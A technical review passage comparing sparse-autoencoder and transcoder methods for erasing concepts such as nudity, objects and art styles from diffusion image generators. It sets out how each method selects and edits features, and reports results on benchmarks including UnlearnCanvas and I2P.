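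### What earlier methods could find

Researchers had found concepts inside diffusion models before SAEs were trained on these models. One approach looks for directions in the activations at the U-Net's bottleneck. Asyrp (Kwon et al., 2022) trains a small module for each concept. The module for "smiling" produces a shift. Adding this shift to the bottleneck activation makes a face smile, and adding a larger multiple of it makes the smile bigger.

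Such a direction can change more than the concept it is named after. He, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *CASL*, varied the strength of Asyrp's smile direction and found that the person's identity, hairstyle and apparent gender also changed. They argue that the direction mixes several simpler ones, and that an SAE could separate them.

Another approach uses maps of the cross-attention weights, like those for the cat and the bird. Each map belongs to a word in the prompt, which limits their use for safety. When "japanese body" produces a nude image, there is no map for "nude" to inspect because the word isn't in the prompt.

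An SAE feature can be active regardless of the words in the prompt, and a single training run produces thousands of directions without anyone choosing the concepts beforehand. However, a developer has to search for the smiling features in an SAE, whereas with Asyrp they know from the start which direction is for smiling.

### Scoring features for a named concept

Cywiński and Deja's SAeUron finds them by comparing images that show the concept with images that don't. For a concept $c$, let $D_c$ be activations from images of the concept and $D_{\neg c}$ activations from other images. If $\mu_i(D)$ is the average strength of feature $i$ over a set $D$, the score is

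$$\mathrm{score}_i = \frac{\mu_i(D_c)}{\sum_j \mu_j(D_c)} - \frac{\mu_i(D_{\neg c})}{\sum_j \mu_j(D_{\neg c})}.$$

Each fraction is the feature's share of all feature activity, so the score is the share on the concept's images minus the share on the others. (The full formula also adds a tiny constant to each denominator to avoid division by zero.) A made-up example with dogs shows the effect:

| | Dog images | Other images | Score |
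|---|---|---|---|
| All features together | 20 | 20 | |
| Snout feature | 4 (20%) | 0.2 (1%) | 0.19 |
| Fur feature | 3 (15%) | 2 (10%) | 0.05 |

The two features look about equally important if only dog images are considered. Comparing dog images with other images shows that the fur feature is also common in the others, so removing it would damage them.

A feature can score high for one concept and still respond strongly to a similar one. Suppose the other images show 19 objects in equal numbers, and the snout feature is as strong on cats as on dogs but inactive on the remaining 18. Its average over the other images is 4/19, or about 0.21, and its score is still 0.19. Before using a high-scoring feature, a developer should check its average for each other concept separately.

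The choice of comparison images matters for sensitive content too. To find nudity features, Cywiński and Deja looked for features that were strong on the prompts "naked man" and "naked woman" but inactive on everyday captions. Nearly every image in the first group shows a person, but many in the second do not, so features for people in general could also score well. Images of clothed people would be a better comparison.

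Cywiński and Deja calculate the scores separately at each denoising step, using 80 prompts per object or 20 per style, so the selected features can change as the image forms. They exclude dead features and the 1% that are active most often. Only a tiny fraction of the remaining features score well above zero.

To check the selection, they took the two best features for each of the 20 objects and tried to identify the object from those 40 features alone. They used activations from the unprompted guidance pass so that the classifier couldn't just detect the text's influence. Accuracy was high at most steps. Forty randomly chosen features also gave accuracy well above chance, so a feature can carry information about an object without being specific to it.

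### Choosing how many features to use, and how strongly

The score ranks the features, but the number to edit and the strength of the edit must be chosen separately. SAeUron multiplies the selected features by a negative number, which pushes the activation away from the concept. One feature and a multiplier of −1 worked for every style. For objects, Cywiński and Deja generated images with different settings and kept the setting that worked best.

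An example of this search uses cats, dogs and towers and covers 56 combinations of eight feature counts, from 1 to 30, and seven multipliers, from 0 to −30. At a multiplier of −15, editing fifteen features instead of one raised unlearning accuracy from 22% to 94% and lowered average accuracy on other objects from 98.8% to 94.9%.

Cywiński and Deja describe the method as robust to these choices because many combinations worked well, but a stronger edit wasn't always more effective. With 30 features, unlearning accuracy was 94.7% at −10, 80.0% at −15 and 97.0% at −20. The best settings also varied widely between objects: one feature at −15 for cats, five at −5 for frogs, and 30 at −25 for trees.

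The search takes a lot of compute because it generates new images for every combination. When Baker repeated it on SDXL Turbo, testing 56 combinations on 980 prompts required 54,880 images for a single concept.

### CASL: learning the match

He and colleagues train the match between features and concepts instead of calculating a score. Their method is CASL (concept-aligned sparse latents). It begins with an ordinary SAE, trained on bottleneck activations. For each concept, CASL then learns a matrix $W$ and an offset $b$ that turn the feature strengths $z$ into a change to the activation:

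$$\Delta h = Wz + b.$$

Training uses 1,000 images per concept. For "smiling", it adjusts $W$ and $b$ so that adding $\Delta h$ moves the image's CLIP vector in the direction from the text "face" to the text "smiling face". A second loss term penalises any change to the pixels, to discourage unnecessary edits. CASL assigns the features with the largest weights in $W$ to the concept.

He and colleagues tested these features by training classifiers on balanced sets of face images, where guessing would be right half the time. The best single feature for smiling gave 67.1% accuracy, and the best 16 gave 99.3%. For "big nose", the figures were 67.5% and 81.8%.

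Editing worked better with fewer features. He and colleagues measured the precision of edits with the editing precision ratio (EPR), which divides the average change in a classifier's score for the target attribute by the average change in its scores for the other attributes. If the smiling score changes by 6 and the others by 2 on average, the EPR is 3. For smiling, the ratio stayed steady as they strengthened an edit to one feature, but fell when they edited several at once. The best set of features for detecting a concept may therefore be larger than the best set for changing it.

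With a single feature, CASL had the highest EPR for all five facial attributes, ahead of Asyrp and four other editing methods. For smiling, CASL scored 4.47 and Asyrp 3.20. But when He and colleagues calculated the ratio with a different attribute classifier, Asyrp scored slightly higher, at 3.74 to CASL's 3.63. They recommend using EPR only to compare methods under the same classifier. The ratio also ignores the direction of change, so an edit that removes a smile can score as high as one that adds it.

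### ESSI: searching without new images

Baker's ESSI (efficient semantic sparse identification) keeps SAeUron's score but replaces the search over generated images with small classifiers that run on saved activations. It works on SDXL Turbo with the SAEs that Surkov and colleagues trained. For dogs, the steps are:

1. **Collect activations.** Generate 25 images from prompts such as "a dog in the jungle", using one denoising step, and save the block's activations. Do the same for the other concepts.
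2. **Mark the concept.** Use SAM 3, a newer segmentation tool, to outline each dog. A position on the activation grid counts as "dog" if more than half of its pixels fall inside the outline.
3. **Rank the features.** Calculate SAeUron's score using only the positions inside the outlines. The jungle then contributes nothing to the ranking.
4. **Choose how many to keep.** Train a probe to separate dog positions from background positions using only the top $k$ features. Find the smallest $k$, up to 64, at which the probe reaches 95% of the accuracy of a probe that uses every feature.
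5. **Choose the strength.** Train another probe on the raw activations. Apply the edit to saved activations and find the weakest multiplier, down to −50, that leaves at most 5% of the previously detected dog positions still detected.

A binary search shortens the fourth step. Suppose the probe with every feature is right 96% of the time, so the target is 91.2%. If a probe with 32 features reaches 94%, the smallest sufficient number is 32 or fewer. If 16 features reach only 90%, the number is between 17 and 32, and the next probe uses 24. Six probes are enough to search 64 possibilities. This assumes that adding features never lowers accuracy, which may not always hold on a small set of images.

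Using raw activations in the fifth step is useful because a probe limited to the selected features would stop detecting the dog as soon as the edit changed them, even if other features still encoded it. The check covers only one block, though. Baker notes that later blocks and the prompt can bring the concept back, so the final test still has to use finished images.

ESSI therefore generates images before the search but not during it. Like SAeUron and CASL, it learns what a concept looks like from images.

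### How the methods compare

Baker tested five methods on the 20 UnlearnCanvas objects, using the same SAEs for each. Three were ESSI, SAeUron and CASL. Gurnee and colleagues had used the other two, adaptive thresholding and optimal sparse probing (OSP), on language models. Adaptive thresholding trains a series of probes and drops the least useful features each time. OSP searches for the best set of features of a given size. The results below are for the composition block. Baker also retrained the benchmark's classifiers, because the published style classifier was right on only 6% of a sample of SDXL Turbo images.

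The removal columns give the mean of unlearning accuracy (UA) and in-domain retain accuracy (IRA), which is about 0.5 for an edit that does nothing. The "automatic" strength comes from ESSI's probe, and the "tuned" strength comes from a search over generated images. The last column gives the EPR for inserting an object into a picture of something else, at the tuned strength with its sign reversed.

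| Method | Operations to select features, per concept | Removal, automatic | Removal, tuned | Insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESSI | 27.8 trillion | 0.833 | 0.911 | 2.64 |
| Adaptive thresholding | 27.8 trillion | 0.830 | 0.845 | 2.52 |
| OSP | 27.9 trillion | 0.830 | 0.804 | 1.88 |
| SAeUron | 250 quadrillion | 0.850 | 0.960 | 2.48 |
| CASL | 56.3 quadrillion | 0.503 | 0.502 | 0.51 |

SAeUron removes objects best at either strength, but ESSI comes close, reaching 0.833 with about 9,000 times fewer operations. For ESSI to reach 0.911, it needs a search over seven strengths with 980 images each, which adds 30.6 quadrillion operations. ESSI then uses only about eight times fewer operations than SAeUron.

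The 27.8 trillion figure also looks incomplete, because the 25 images that ESSI starts with would alone take about 110 trillion operations, at roughly 4.5 trillion per image. Even with those included, the automatic version would need well over 1,000 times less computation than SAeUron, so ESSI still makes it practical to search for hundreds of concepts.

The result may not be good enough for a safety filter. At automatic strength, ESSI's mean of 0.833 comes from an IRA of 99.0% and a UA of only 67.6%, so the classifier still finds the object in about a third of the images. SAeUron's UA at automatic strength is 72.2%. Tuning on generated images raises UA to 82.7% for ESSI and 93.7% for SAeUron, a large gain for anyone who needs reliable blocking.

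For insertion, the ranking depends on how one sets the strength. ESSI has the highest EPR of any combination, 2.64, but only with the compute-intensive tuned strength. When Baker used a probe to choose the strength directly, SAeUron scored 2.59, adaptive thresholding 2.48 and ESSI 1.99. These figures come from one random seed and 19 edited images per object, so small differences between them are unreliable.

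CASL did poorly at both tasks, and its edits damaged the images. At automatic strength, its FID against the unedited images was 89.7, compared with 9.9 for ESSI. Baker attributes CASL's poor results to the change of setting. He et al. had tested it on models that generate only faces, churches or dogs, mostly with facial attributes and many denoising steps, whereas Baker used 20 varied objects and a one-step model. (Baker gives the original model as Stable Diffusion 1.5, which doesn't match the models He et al. list.) Baker also had to guess some training settings, and trying more than 30 combinations didn't help.

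The design of CASL's edit probably contributed, because it multiplies the selected feature's existing strength and so changes nothing where that feature is inactive. In an image with no dog, a dog feature is likely to be at zero, and multiplying zero can't add a dog. CASL's insertion EPR was exactly zero for 13 of the 20 objects.

Averages over 20 objects also hide some complete failures. At automatic strength, ESSI scored a perfect 1.00 for frogs, butterflies and waterfalls, but about 0.5 for sea, birds and humans, no better than the unmodified model. Tuning the strength fixed the failure for birds and mostly fixed it for sea, but humans stayed at 0.51.

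Baker suggests that a few features may not be enough to represent some concepts, or that some concepts are missing from some blocks. That can't fully explain the result for humans, because SAeUron scored 0.91 at automatic strength with the same SAE and block. The SAE evidently had usable features, but ESSI didn't select enough of the right ones, probably because it stops at the smallest set that can recognise a human. A single feature for faces might be enough to recognise a person, but removing one means changing every feature that helps to draw them. Developers building a filter for nudity or violence, where people are usually the subject, should therefore check the selected features on generated images, even if the search didn't need any.

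## Why generated images are needed, and methods that start from the prompt

A developer building a filter needs generated images to collect activations, find out what features mean, choose an edit, and measure whether the edit worked. Generating these images takes computing time, and for sensitive content, someone has to produce and store the kind of picture the filter is meant to prevent. Several teams avoid much of this by using sparse features of the text embedding, which is computed before the image is generated.

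### Where the images come in

The denoising network computes activations only while it processes a noisy image. Collecting them takes little compute in a one-step model, because the input is pure noise and a single pass gives every activation. But collecting activations from step 30 of a 50-step model requires running the 29 steps before it.

Interpreting a feature also requires looking at images. Labelled photographs could show where a feature is active, but not how editing the feature changes a generated image.

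Even features with clear meanings can have unexpected effects. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PEAK*, trained an SAE on the denoising network of Stable Diffusion 1.4 and used heatmaps to find features for particular body parts. They then set some of these features to zero and counted NudeNet's detections on I2P:

| Features set to zero | Armpits | Belly | Breasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 115 | 132 | 283 |
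| Two armpit features | 21 | 90 | 194 |
| One belly feature | 102 | 37 | 250 |
| Three breast features | 38 | 52 | 7 |

Each group had its largest effect on the expected body part, which confirmed the heatmaps. But removing the breast features also removed two thirds of the armpit detections, a side effect that the activations of one block could not have revealed. The model probably drew clothes that covered both.

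Later blocks and the prompt can also restore a concept, so testing requires finished images, even for ESSI, which avoids images only during its search. Baker's evaluation regenerates images from 1,000 prompts for each of 20 concepts, or 20,000 edited images for every method and strength setting.

Every method needs generated images for its final evaluation. Unlearning accuracy, NudeNet counts and FID all measure the model's output images, so showing that even a text-only filter works requires generating thousands of them.

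### Real photographs with added noise

Real images can at least partly replace generated ones for collecting activations. Huang and colleagues did this for PixArt-α by running the network once on each noised photograph.

How much computation a noised photograph saves over generating an image depends on which steps the developer wants activations from. Reaching a random step of a 50-step generation takes about 25 steps on average, while a noised photograph needs one pass. Collecting activations from all 50 steps takes 50 passes with either method. In a one-step model, the photograph adds nothing because it is practically invisible at the highest noise level.

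Noised photographs also differ from what the network processes during generation, when each step starts from the network's own earlier output, including its mistakes and the exaggeration that guidance adds. When Jiang and colleagues fine-tune a model to suppress a concept, they run the original model from pure noise for a random number of steps and train on the result. They argue that this result represents generation better than an independently noised image does.

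This difference matters for safety because activations from photographs could miss the associations a filter has to catch. A photograph captioned "japanese body" shows whatever the photographer took, whereas Stable Diffusion 1.4 often adds nudity when given that prompt. A developer can check for this problem with little compute by training an SAE on noised photographs and measuring how much variance it explains in activations from a few hundred generated images, especially those that show the forbidden concept.

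Photographs can't replace generated images for testing an edit, because there the model's output is the thing being measured.

### Concept Steerers: subtracting a concept from every prompt

A text encoder needs only a prompt, so an SAE trained on its activations needs no images. *Concept Steerers* (Kim and Ghadiyaram, 2025) trained one on the tenth of the 12 layers in Stable Diffusion 1.4's text encoder. The SAE has 3,072 features, 32 of which are active for each token.

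To remove a concept, they write a short text $C$ that describes it. For nudity this is a list of nine terms such as "naked", "topless" and "buttocks". They encode the list with the SAE to get feature strengths $z_C$, and add a multiple of the decoded result to the embedding $x$ of the user's prompt:

$$x_{\text{steered}} = x + W_{\text{dec}}(\lambda z_C).$$

Setting $\lambda = -0.5$ subtracts half the concept. A positive $\lambda$ adds the concept, so the same method can also make a picture more wintry or minimalist.

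The subtracted amount depends on $C$ and $\lambda$ but not on the user's prompt. The method therefore doesn't have to recognise a dangerous request, and it affects even prompts that never mention nudity. Its drawback is that it also changes harmless prompts.

On I2P, the share of images in which NudeNet detected nudity fell from 17.8% to 0.36%. Steering added 0.14 seconds per image to a generation time of about three seconds. FID on everyday captions rose from 16.71 to 18.67, a small loss in image quality. When 22 people compared pairs of safe images, they preferred the steered version 44.7% of the time and the original 44.9%.

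The 0.36% is probably somewhat optimistic, because Kim and Ghadiyaram trained the SAE on the I2P prompts and 0.36% is the best result among the layers, SAE sizes and strengths they compared on that benchmark. Training on the prompts is a milder problem than training a classifier on its test set, since the SAE's training used only text and no labels. On four sets of adversarial prompts that were not in the training data, the method reduced the share of nude images from 70–99% to 2–7%.

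It is less clear how much the SAE contributes. The method uses every feature that is active for $C$, without selecting among them. Since $W_{\text{dec}} z_C$ is the SAE's reconstruction of $C$'s embedding minus a fixed offset, the edit is close to subtracting the embedding of the word list. The negative prompt, a much older technique, puts the unwanted words into the unprompted half of the guidance formula. In Kim and Ghadiyaram's own comparison, it reduced nudity on I2P to 0.74%. If both figures cover all 4,703 prompts, the difference from Concept Steerers is about 18 images. The gap was much wider on the adversarial sets, where the negative prompt averaged 27% and Concept Steerers averaged 4%.

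Kim and Ghadiyaram chose to apply the SAE to the text encoder partly because many image models use the same few text encoders, so one SAE can work for several models. They acknowledge that the method does not use the visual information in the denoising network.

### A Single Neuron Works: one feature from 100 pairs of prompts

In *A Single Neuron Works*, He, Weng and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one behind CASL, subtract a single SAE feature (their "neuron") instead of a whole concept text. They give three reasons for working on text: it blocks content before image generation starts, it avoids the randomness of diffusion, and text activations are smaller and so faster to process.

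Their method, SNCE, finds the feature without generating an image:

1. A language model writes 100 pairs of prompts that differ only in the concept, such as "A photo of a naked woman" and "A photo of a woman".
2. The SAE encodes every token of both prompts. Each feature gets a score, which is the number of token positions where it is active multiplied by its average strength.
3. SNCE discards any feature that is active in the prompts without the concept. This eliminates features for "photo" and "woman".
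4. It ranks the rest by their score on the prompts with the concept and keeps the first.

For nudity, SNCE selected feature 2755 of 3,072. To block nudity, it takes the feature's strength on a list of nudity words, multiplies it by 0.8 and subtracts that amount of the feature direction from the user's prompt. Like Concept Steerers, it makes the same subtraction for every prompt.

Using one feature reduced NudeNet's detections on I2P from 646 to 25. Using the top 20 features reduced them to 17 but raised FID from 15.85 to 16.64. The SAE's training data again included I2P.

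Violence was harder to block. The share of images that a detector flagged on I2P's violence prompts fell from 40.1% to 17.7%, and two methods that change the model's weights did slightly better, ESD with 16.7% and RECE with 14.2%. The prompt pairs may explain why. In all five violence pairs that He, Weng and colleagues print, the two prompts differ by the word "bleeding", "bloody" or a close equivalent, and one pair keeps a knife in both prompts. The selected feature may therefore represent blood, so it could miss a fight or a man with a gun when the image shows no blood.

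### Interpret then Deactivate: changing only what is there

Tian, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing*, take more care to protect other concepts. They point out that "nudity" and "person" share features related to the human body, so switching off every feature active for "nudity" would damage ordinary pictures of people. Their method, Interpret then Deactivate (ItD), compares the concept to be erased with a list of concepts to keep.

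For each concept, ItD takes every feature's highest strength over the concept's tokens and keeps the strongest features. "Bill Clinton" has two tokens, so a feature that is strong on either can qualify. If $F_{\text{tar}}$ is the set for the target and $F_r$ the set for a concept $r$ on the list, ItD edits only

$$\hat{F}_{\text{tar}} = F_{\text{tar}} \setminus \bigcup_{r} F_r,$$

which leaves the target's features that no listed concept shares. It multiplies their strengths by a factor $\tau$, decodes the result and passes it on. To erase several concepts, it combines their sets, with no further training. A check on the SAE's reconstruction error decides which prompts to edit and leaves the rest alone.

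The protection worked well for celebrities. After ItD erased 50 of them at once, a celebrity detector recognised none of the 50, while its accuracy on 100 others was 89%, about the same as with the unmodified model. This test favoured ItD because the SAE's training prompts included the names of both groups, but ItD also had little effect on 10,000 user-written prompts from outside the training data.

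For nudity, Tian and colleagues used four target words: "nudity", "naked", "erotic" and "sexual". Detections on I2P fell from 743 to 18. Ten of those 18 were male genitalia, compared with seven for the unmodified model, so that category did not improve even though the total fell.

Unlike the two subtraction methods, ItD rescales features, so it can weaken nudity only when the prompt activates one of the selected features. Its success on I2P therefore suggests that the text embedding often encodes nudity even when the prompt doesn't mention it. The evidence isn't conclusive, because replacing an embedding with the SAE's imperfect reconstruction may also remove some of the nudity.

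### BLOCK: replacing the layer between text and image

SAEs that sit beside a model are easy to remove. Kumar, Joly and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models*, build the sparse features into the model instead. In newer generators, a projection layer converts the text encoder's output to the width that the image network uses, and all token information passes through it. Their method, BLOCK, replaces this layer with a transcoder, a relative of the SAE that reproduces a layer's output from its input through sparse features:

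$$z = \mathrm{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{y} = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

Here $x$ is a token's vector from the text encoder, and $\hat{y}$ should match the original layer's output. The transcoder has 16 times as many features as $x$ has entries, and uses 32 features at a time.

Training needs only prompts, the text encoder and the original layer. Kumar and colleagues reused SAeUron's object prompts, each in ten styles and once without a style, for a total of 17,600. Stable Diffusion 3.5 (SD3.5) and Flux need a second transcoder, because these models also receive a vector summarising the whole prompt through another small network. Each prompt gives only one such vector, so the second transcoder needed 330,000 training pairs, made from 30,000 COCO captions in the same 11 versions. Training took 101 minutes for SD3.5 and 90 for Flux.

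To find a concept's features, BLOCK runs the concept's tokens through the transcoder and records which features are active. For "Van Gogh", it takes the 32 features active on each token and combines the lists. BLOCK doesn't compare these features with those of other concepts, so features that "Van Gogh" shares with other painters also end up on the list.

**Rewriting the decoder.** BLOCK also records the 32 features active on an empty token, which stands for no text. It pairs each concept feature $i$ with an empty-token feature $\pi(i)$ and replaces the concept feature's direction:

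$$W_{\text{dec}}^{(i)} \leftarrow \frac{z_\emptyset^{(\pi(i))}}{z_t^{(i)} + \varepsilon}\, W_{\text{dec}}^{(\pi(i))},$$

where $z_t$ and $z_\emptyset$ are the strengths on the concept and on the empty token, and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero.

Suppose, for example, that each token activates two features. "Cat" activates feature 5 at strength 4 and feature 9 at strength 2, while the empty token activates feature 1 at strength 3 and feature 2 at strength 1. BLOCK replaces direction 5 with ¾ of direction 1, and direction 9 with ½ of direction 2. When a user types "cat", the transcoder then outputs 4 × ¾ = 3 of direction 1 and 2 × ½ = 1 of direction 2, so the image network receives the empty token's output in place of "cat".

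If "lynx" activates feature 5 at strength 2 and feature 7 at strength 3, feature 7's contribution stays the same, but feature 5 contributes 1.5 times direction 1 instead of what "cat" and "lynx" share. This helps if the developer wants to block synonyms, but does damage if the lynx should stay. A prompt that activates neither feature 5 nor feature 9 passes through unchanged, even if the model then draws a cat.

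Kumar and colleagues tested the method on UnlearnCanvas objects and ten styles. The benchmark's style classifier was right on only 4% of SD3.5 and 2% of Flux images, so they used LLaVA, a vision-language model, as the classifier. But LLaVA recognised the requested style in only 62.1% of unmodified SD3.5 images and 31.8% of unmodified Flux images. The "unmodified" UA in the table is 100% minus the classifier's accuracy, which is roughly what a method that does nothing would score.

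| Erased | UA, unmodified | UA, UCE | UA, BLOCK | Accuracy, unmodified | IRA, BLOCK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD3.5 styles | 37.9% | 61.8% | 69.6% | 62.1% | 67.3% |
| SD3.5 objects | 5.7% | 84.5% | 68.0% | 94.3% | 93.0% |
| Flux styles | 68.2% | 67.4% | 88.6% | 31.8% | 36.1% |
| Flux objects | 4.7% | 87.5% | 93.2% | 95.3% | 96.6% |

BLOCK scored 88.6% for Flux styles, but an untouched model would score about 68%. By the same comparison, UCE had no measurable effect on them. BLOCK's IRA on Flux is low because Flux draws these styles poorly to begin with, not because BLOCK damaged the model. The object results are easier to interpret. On Flux, BLOCK removed nearly all the target objects and left others intact. On SD3.5, the classifier still found about a third of the objects BLOCK was meant to erase. UCE removed more, but its IRA was only 82.2%.

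What the training prompts cover matters here, as it did for SAeUron. When Kumar and colleagues trained SD3.5's transcoder on five of the ten styles, UA was 71.2% for those five and 52.6% for the others.

On Flux with I2P prompts, BLOCK reduced nudity detections from 605 to 153, compared with 173 for UCE and 199 for EraseAnything, which retrains the model. BLOCK raised FID from 21.32 to 22.78, while UCE raised it to 30.71. BLOCK was the best of the methods tested, but about a quarter of the detections remained.

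Erasing another concept takes about a second, and the transcoder adds around half a second per image. Kumar and colleagues describe the block as permanent because removing the transcoder leaves the model without a layer it needs. The protection is weaker when the model's original weights are already public, because anyone can copy the original layer back. They also report that adversarial prompts succeeded less often against their method than against the two weight-editing methods they compared it with, though such prompts still often worked.

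### What a prompt leaves out

Text methods take less compute to train. Training BLOCK's transcoders took less than two hours per model on an A100, while SAeUron's SAEs each took more than a day on a smaller graphics card, not counting the time to generate the images. Text methods can also match activation methods when the prompt names the concept. Kumar and colleagues ran SAeUron on SD3.5 and got a UA of 66.5% for styles and 64.5% for objects, three or four points below BLOCK. But UnlearnCanvas prompts always name what they ask for, so this comparison doesn't test whether text methods miss concepts that the prompt leaves unnamed.

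I2P is a better test because most of its prompts don't name the problem. Tian and colleagues describe them as containing no inappropriate words. These are the totals for nudity:

| Method | Where it acts | Model | Detections before | After | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNCE, one feature | Text encoder | SD 1.4 | 646 | 25 | 3.9% |
| ItD | Text encoder | SD 1.4 | 743 | 18 | 2.4% |
| BLOCK | Between text and image | Flux | 605 | 153 | 25.3% |
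| PEAK | Denoising network | SD 1.4 | 582 | 6 | 1.0% |

The text methods SNCE and ItD removed more than 95% of detections in this test, so such methods can block nudity that the prompt does not name. Jiang and colleagues argue that text methods only break the link between words and a concept and leave the model's visual knowledge of it intact. PEAK's lower total is consistent with this, but PEAK also retrains the denoising network, so the position of its SAE may not explain the difference.

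Small differences between rows mean little. Three teams used the same model, detector and confidence threshold (0.6), but counted 582, 646 and 743 detections before any edit. Percentages also vary. Kim and Ghadiyaram report 0.87% for UCE on I2P, while He, Weng and colleagues report 10.3% on only the sexual prompts in I2P, although both give 17.8% for the unmodified model.

BLOCK may leave much more nudity because of how it edits. Concept Steerers and SNCE push every prompt away from nudity, whereas BLOCK acts only when a token activates a feature on its list. This can't be the whole explanation, because ItD has a similar limitation and did far better. Flux is also a different model with different text encoders, and BLOCK's 17,600 prompts cover everyday objects and styles, so its features for nudity may be poor.

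I2P also can't fully separate what a user asks for from what the model adds. Some of its prompts strongly hint at nudity. Kim and Ghadiyaram show one that includes "unwrapped smooth body", which a text encoder can easily place near "naked". The neutral prompt "japanese body" is a harder case. Some of the associations that lead to nude images for this prompt may be in the text encoder, which also learned from captioned web images. The rest exist only in the denoising network, where a text feature can't detect them.

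The totals above mix both kinds of prompt. A developer choosing whether to intervene on text or activations should separate the two by running a classifier on the text embeddings and counting detections only for prompts in which it finds no trace of nudity. A fixed subtraction might still reduce nudity in that group, because it doesn't depend on the prompt. ItD and BLOCK would have almost nothing to act on, and any remaining nudity would have to be caught in the denoising network or in the finished image.

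## Blocking a concept by editing its features

SAeUron, a method by Cywiński and Deja, acts inside the denoising network, where a filter can catch nudity even when nothing in the prompt suggests it. It runs an SAE on the output of one cross-attention block of Stable Diffusion and changes the forbidden concept's features at every denoising step. This reliably removes many concepts, but it can also spoil the images it changes.

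### How SAeUron changes a feature

Before generating anything, a developer uses SAeUron's score to choose the concept's features for each step. The developer also records two averages for each chosen feature: its strength over a mixed set of images, $\mu_i(D)$, and its strength over images of the concept, $\mu_i(D_c)$. During generation, the edit then runs at each of the 256 image positions:

1. The SAE encodes the activation as a list of feature strengths $z$.
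2. For each chosen feature, the edit tests whether $z_i$ is greater than $\mu_i(D)$. If it isn't, the feature stays as it is.
3. If it is, the edit replaces $z_i$ with $z_i' = \gamma\,\mu_i(D_c)\,z_i$, where the multiplier $\gamma$ is negative.
4. The SAE decodes the changed list. The edit adds back the part of the activation that the SAE had failed to rebuild, and passes the result to the next block.

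Suppose the multiplier is −20, the feature's mean on images of the concept is 0.5, and its current strength is 2. The new strength is −20 × 0.5 × 2 = −20. The feature was adding 2 units of its direction to the activation and now subtracts 20, so the edit reverses the feature instead of merely switching it off. Nothing else in the activation changes, and the whole edit amounts to

$$x' = x + \sum_i (z_i' - z_i)\, f_i,$$

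which in this example is a shift of −22 units along one feature direction. Switching the feature off would have shifted it by only −2.

To block a concept, its features have to be reversed rather than just switched off. When Cywiński and Deja tried different settings on cats, dogs and towers, multiplying features by 0 never gave an unlearning accuracy above 8.7%, even with 30 features. Multiplying 20 features by −20 gave 95.7%. This is probably because other blocks also help to draw objects, so a reversed feature has to outweigh what the rest of the network contributes.

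The test in the second step is lenient because most features are zero at most positions, which makes their averages low. For example, a feature with strength 2 at one position in 100 and zero elsewhere has a mean of 0.02, so almost any activity will pass the test.

The formula in the third step multiplies by the feature's average strength, although Cywiński and Deja describe the multiplier as normalised by that average, which would mean dividing by it. With a mean of 2 instead of 0.5, the new strength in the example would be −80. Features that are strong on average are therefore changed much more, and a multiplier of −20 can have very different effects on two features or in two SAEs.

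SAeUron edits features in both the prompted and unprompted guidance passes, although its SAE was trained only on the prompted one. Guidance doesn't amplify a change made in both passes, which may be another reason the multipliers have to be so large.

### What the edit removes

On UnlearnCanvas, Cywiński and Deja report these scores:

| Erased | UA | IRA | CRA | Features | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
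| Styles | 95.8% | 99.1% | 99.4% | 1 | −1 |
| Objects | 78.8% | 95.5% | 95.6% | 1 to 30 | −5 to −30 |

The style results are close to ideal. Objects are harder to block, and the average obscures large differences between them. After blocking, the classifier found the target in fewer than 13% of images for 13 of the 20 objects. The rates were much higher for the other seven, including 50% for towers, 53% for butterflies, 67% for trees and 73% for statues. The rate for humans was 91%, so reversing 25 features at −20 had almost no effect on whether the model drew a person.

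SalUn, which retrains selected model weights, does better on objects, with a UA of 86.9%, an IRA of 96.4% and a CRA of 99.6%. But SAeUron leaves the weights unchanged and lets a developer check what the chosen features respond to before using them. It also slows generation by only 1.92%.

On the I2P prompts, SAeUron cut NudeNet's detections of exposed body parts from 743 to 18. Nine of the remaining 18 were armpits or feet, four were female breasts, three were buttocks, one was a belly and one was male genitalia. Image quality on everyday captions barely changed (FID rose from 14.04 to 14.37). ItD, which edits only the text embedding, also left 18 detections, so this test shows no advantage for working inside the network.

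The method did poorly on harms that have no single look. Cywiński and Deja ran the full I2P benchmark with Q16, a classifier for inappropriate images:

| Category | Flagged, unmodified | Flagged, SAeUron |
|---|---|---|
| Hate | 44.2% | 45.4% |
| Harassment | 37.5% | 40.7% |
| Violence | 46.3% | 46.9% |
| Self-harm | 47.9% | 41.6% |
| Shocking | 59.5% | 53.9% |
| Illegal activity | 40.0% | 36.3% |
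| Overall | 46.9% | 44.6% |

Safe Latent Diffusion, which steers through the guidance formula, reduced the overall share to 28.2% at medium strength. Cywiński and Deja explain their result by the fact that the SAE's features represent visible things, such as a cat's ears or whiskers. Such features suit nudity or blood, but harassment depends on what is happening between the people in a picture. This kind of edit is therefore unlikely to block harassment and similar categories.

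A real filter also has to block several concepts at once. SAeUron can combine their feature sets without retraining anything, and Cywiński and Deja used this to remove six styles while preserving other concepts better than the retraining methods did. *SAEmnesia* (Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues, 2025) reports weaker results for objects. SAeUron's unlearning accuracy was 98% for bears alone, 56% for bears and cats, and 64% for nine objects. With nine objects removed, the classifiers recognised the content that should have remained in only 48% of images. The SAEmnesia method, which uses labelled images to tie each concept to one feature, reached 92% unlearning accuracy on the same nine-object task, and the classifiers recognised the remaining content in 61% of images.

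### Two sets of scores for one method

The object scores above are not the only ones in print. Cassano and colleagues give quite different figures for SAeUron in *SAEmnesia*, and repeat them in a later paper:

| Source of SAeUron's object scores | UA | IRA | CRA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cywiński and Deja | 78.8% | 95.5% | 95.6% | 90.0% |
| Cassano and colleagues | 87.2% | 85.6% | 74.1% | 82.3% |

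SAeUron's scores in *SAEmnesia* differ from the published ones because Cassano and colleagues found an inconsistency in how SAeUron's public code computed the metrics and recomputed the scores with a corrected procedure. They don't describe the inconsistency further. Different edit strengths can't explain the difference, because the multipliers they list for SAeUron match the published ones for all 20 objects.

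An earlier version of the SAeUron paper reported 84.2%, 90.1% and 76.8%, which are much closer to the recomputed scores. But that version used different settings from the final one, with about two features per object on average, so the comparison can't show which calculation is right.

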